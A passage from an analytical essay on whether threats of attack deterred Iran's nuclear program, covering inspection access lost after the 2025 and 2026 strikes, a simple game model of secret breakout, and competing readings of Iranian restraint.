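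Even so, Iran seems never to have received a believable promise. It had complied with the 2015 agreement and lost the benefits anyway. An American promise would not necessarily have bound Israel, which had rejected that agreement from the start. By 2026 some of the attackers' aims went beyond the nuclear program, and a government that expects its enemies to seek its overthrow has little to gain by giving up uranium. This is a severe case of the assurance dilemma, because the forces that made the threat believable could also kill Iran's leader whether or not he complied.

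Najafi was speaking for a government at war, so his statement is poor evidence of what Iran's leaders privately believed. The letter of 2 February is somewhat better evidence because it made the same connection between threats and inspections almost four weeks before the war.

### What inspectors lost

| Period | What the IAEA could inspect |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | The enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, regularly |
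| June 2025 to February 2026 | 12 of 13 undamaged facilities at least once, but none of the bombed ones |
| March to November 2026 | Only the Bushehr power plant |

The IAEA aims to detect within a month any diversion of enough highly enriched uranium for one weapon. By November 2026 it had gone 17 months without checking Iran's stock. It also had not known since 2021 how many centrifuges Iran had, which made a small hidden plant harder to rule out.

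Najafi blames the attacks for this, while the Western governments blame Iran. Each is partly right, because bombing drove the inspectors out and Iran has since kept them away from sites they are ready to visit. Speaking for those governments in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, Farrey (2026) acknowledged that safety concerns had affected inspections but said that nothing now prevented the inspectors from returning.

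The attackers' own intelligence was excellent in some respects. Israel found Iranian commanders and nuclear scientists in their homes in 2025, and the allies located Khamenei in 2026. But being able to locate people does not reveal what is in a tunnel. Secret intelligence also cannot let Iran show the world that it has stopped, as an inspector's report can. As after Osirak, the attackers damaged the facilities they knew about and had more trouble learning about whatever remained.

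In the game, losing inspections raises r, the chance of a secret crossing, while fewer working centrifuges should lower it. The net effect of the strikes depends mostly on where the 440.9 kilograms are. If r ended up above the same 54%, the attackers would have reason to strike again even if Iran had stopped.

### Did deterrence fail, or was it ever there?

One reading is that threats restrained Iran for years and then stopped working. American intelligence took this view of the earlier period in 2007, judging that Iran had halted its weapons program in 2003 mainly because of international pressure. Barak's first explanation of Iran's behavior in 2012 was similar. The fact that the stock stayed below 240 kilograms supports this reading, as do the four years in which Iran enriched to 60% without stockpiling uranium at 90%. But international pressure included sanctions as well as force, and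 Iran's restraint may have had several causes.

Iran's government says there was nothing to deter because it never wanted a weapon. Najafi points out that the IAEA has never reported the diversion of even "one gram" of nuclear material. But the IAEA has been unable to account for activities at several undeclared sites, and Iran had little civilian use for so much uranium enriched to 60%. A more persuasive version of this argument does not rely on Iran's good faith. Iran may have wanted the ability to build a bomb, for leverage and as insurance, but seen no advantage in building one. In that case, it would have stopped where it did without any threat of attack.

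The third possibility is that the attacks were preventive and would have come whatever Iran did. Najafi holds this view too, and says the real American aim is to force Iran to surrender. Netanyahu's order of November 2024 gives this view some support, since most of the growth in the 60% stock came after it, but governments often prepare attacks that they never launch. In June 2025 the United States struck three nuclear sites in one night, and a ceasefire followed, which looks more like a limited attempt to stop a program. The memorandum of 2026 also suggests that Washington would have accepted some terms, though Israel may not have accepted the same ones.

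Two kinds of records could help distinguish between these readings. Minutes of Iran's Supreme National Security Council from 2012 and from 2021 to 2025 might show whether anyone proposed enriching uranium to 90% and was overruled because of the danger of attack. If the minutes don't mention that danger, this would favor the view that Iran stopped for its own reasons. Israeli and American records might show whether any Iranian concession would have persuaded leaders to call off the attacks. If those leaders had decided on war before hearing Iran's last offer, the strikes were purely preventive.

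Until such records appear, each reading fits some years better than it fits the whole period. Fear of attack probably influenced how Iran managed its 20% uranium in 2012 and 2013. The evidence for that influence is much weaker after 2021, since Iran moved steadily toward the line and stopped only at a point that suited it as a bargainer. The prevention reading is strongest for February 2026, when the attackers killed Iran's head of state and bombed a program that Iran had said was no longer enriching uranium.

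### Why a nuclear rival would be different

Because Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, two nuclear-armed states could attack it in 2025 and again eight months later, and could make removing its government an aim of the second war. Either step would risk the attacker's own destruction if taken against a nuclear power.

The attacks were still expensive. By November 2026 the US Defense Department put American military spending on the war at $48.3 billion, and Iran's blockade of the strait had caused a global fuel crisis. Most of these costs came from Iran's geography and missiles, which it had long before the war. The United States attacked anyway, so its leaders either expected a much smaller k or thought L was very large.

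Iran had also declared 22 nuclear facilities to inspectors under a treaty, and for years its enemies could learn from the inspectors' reports roughly how much uranium it had and where most of it was. A nuclear-armed rival under no such treaty would not have to open its program to inspectors, and its enemies would have much less information for choosing targets.
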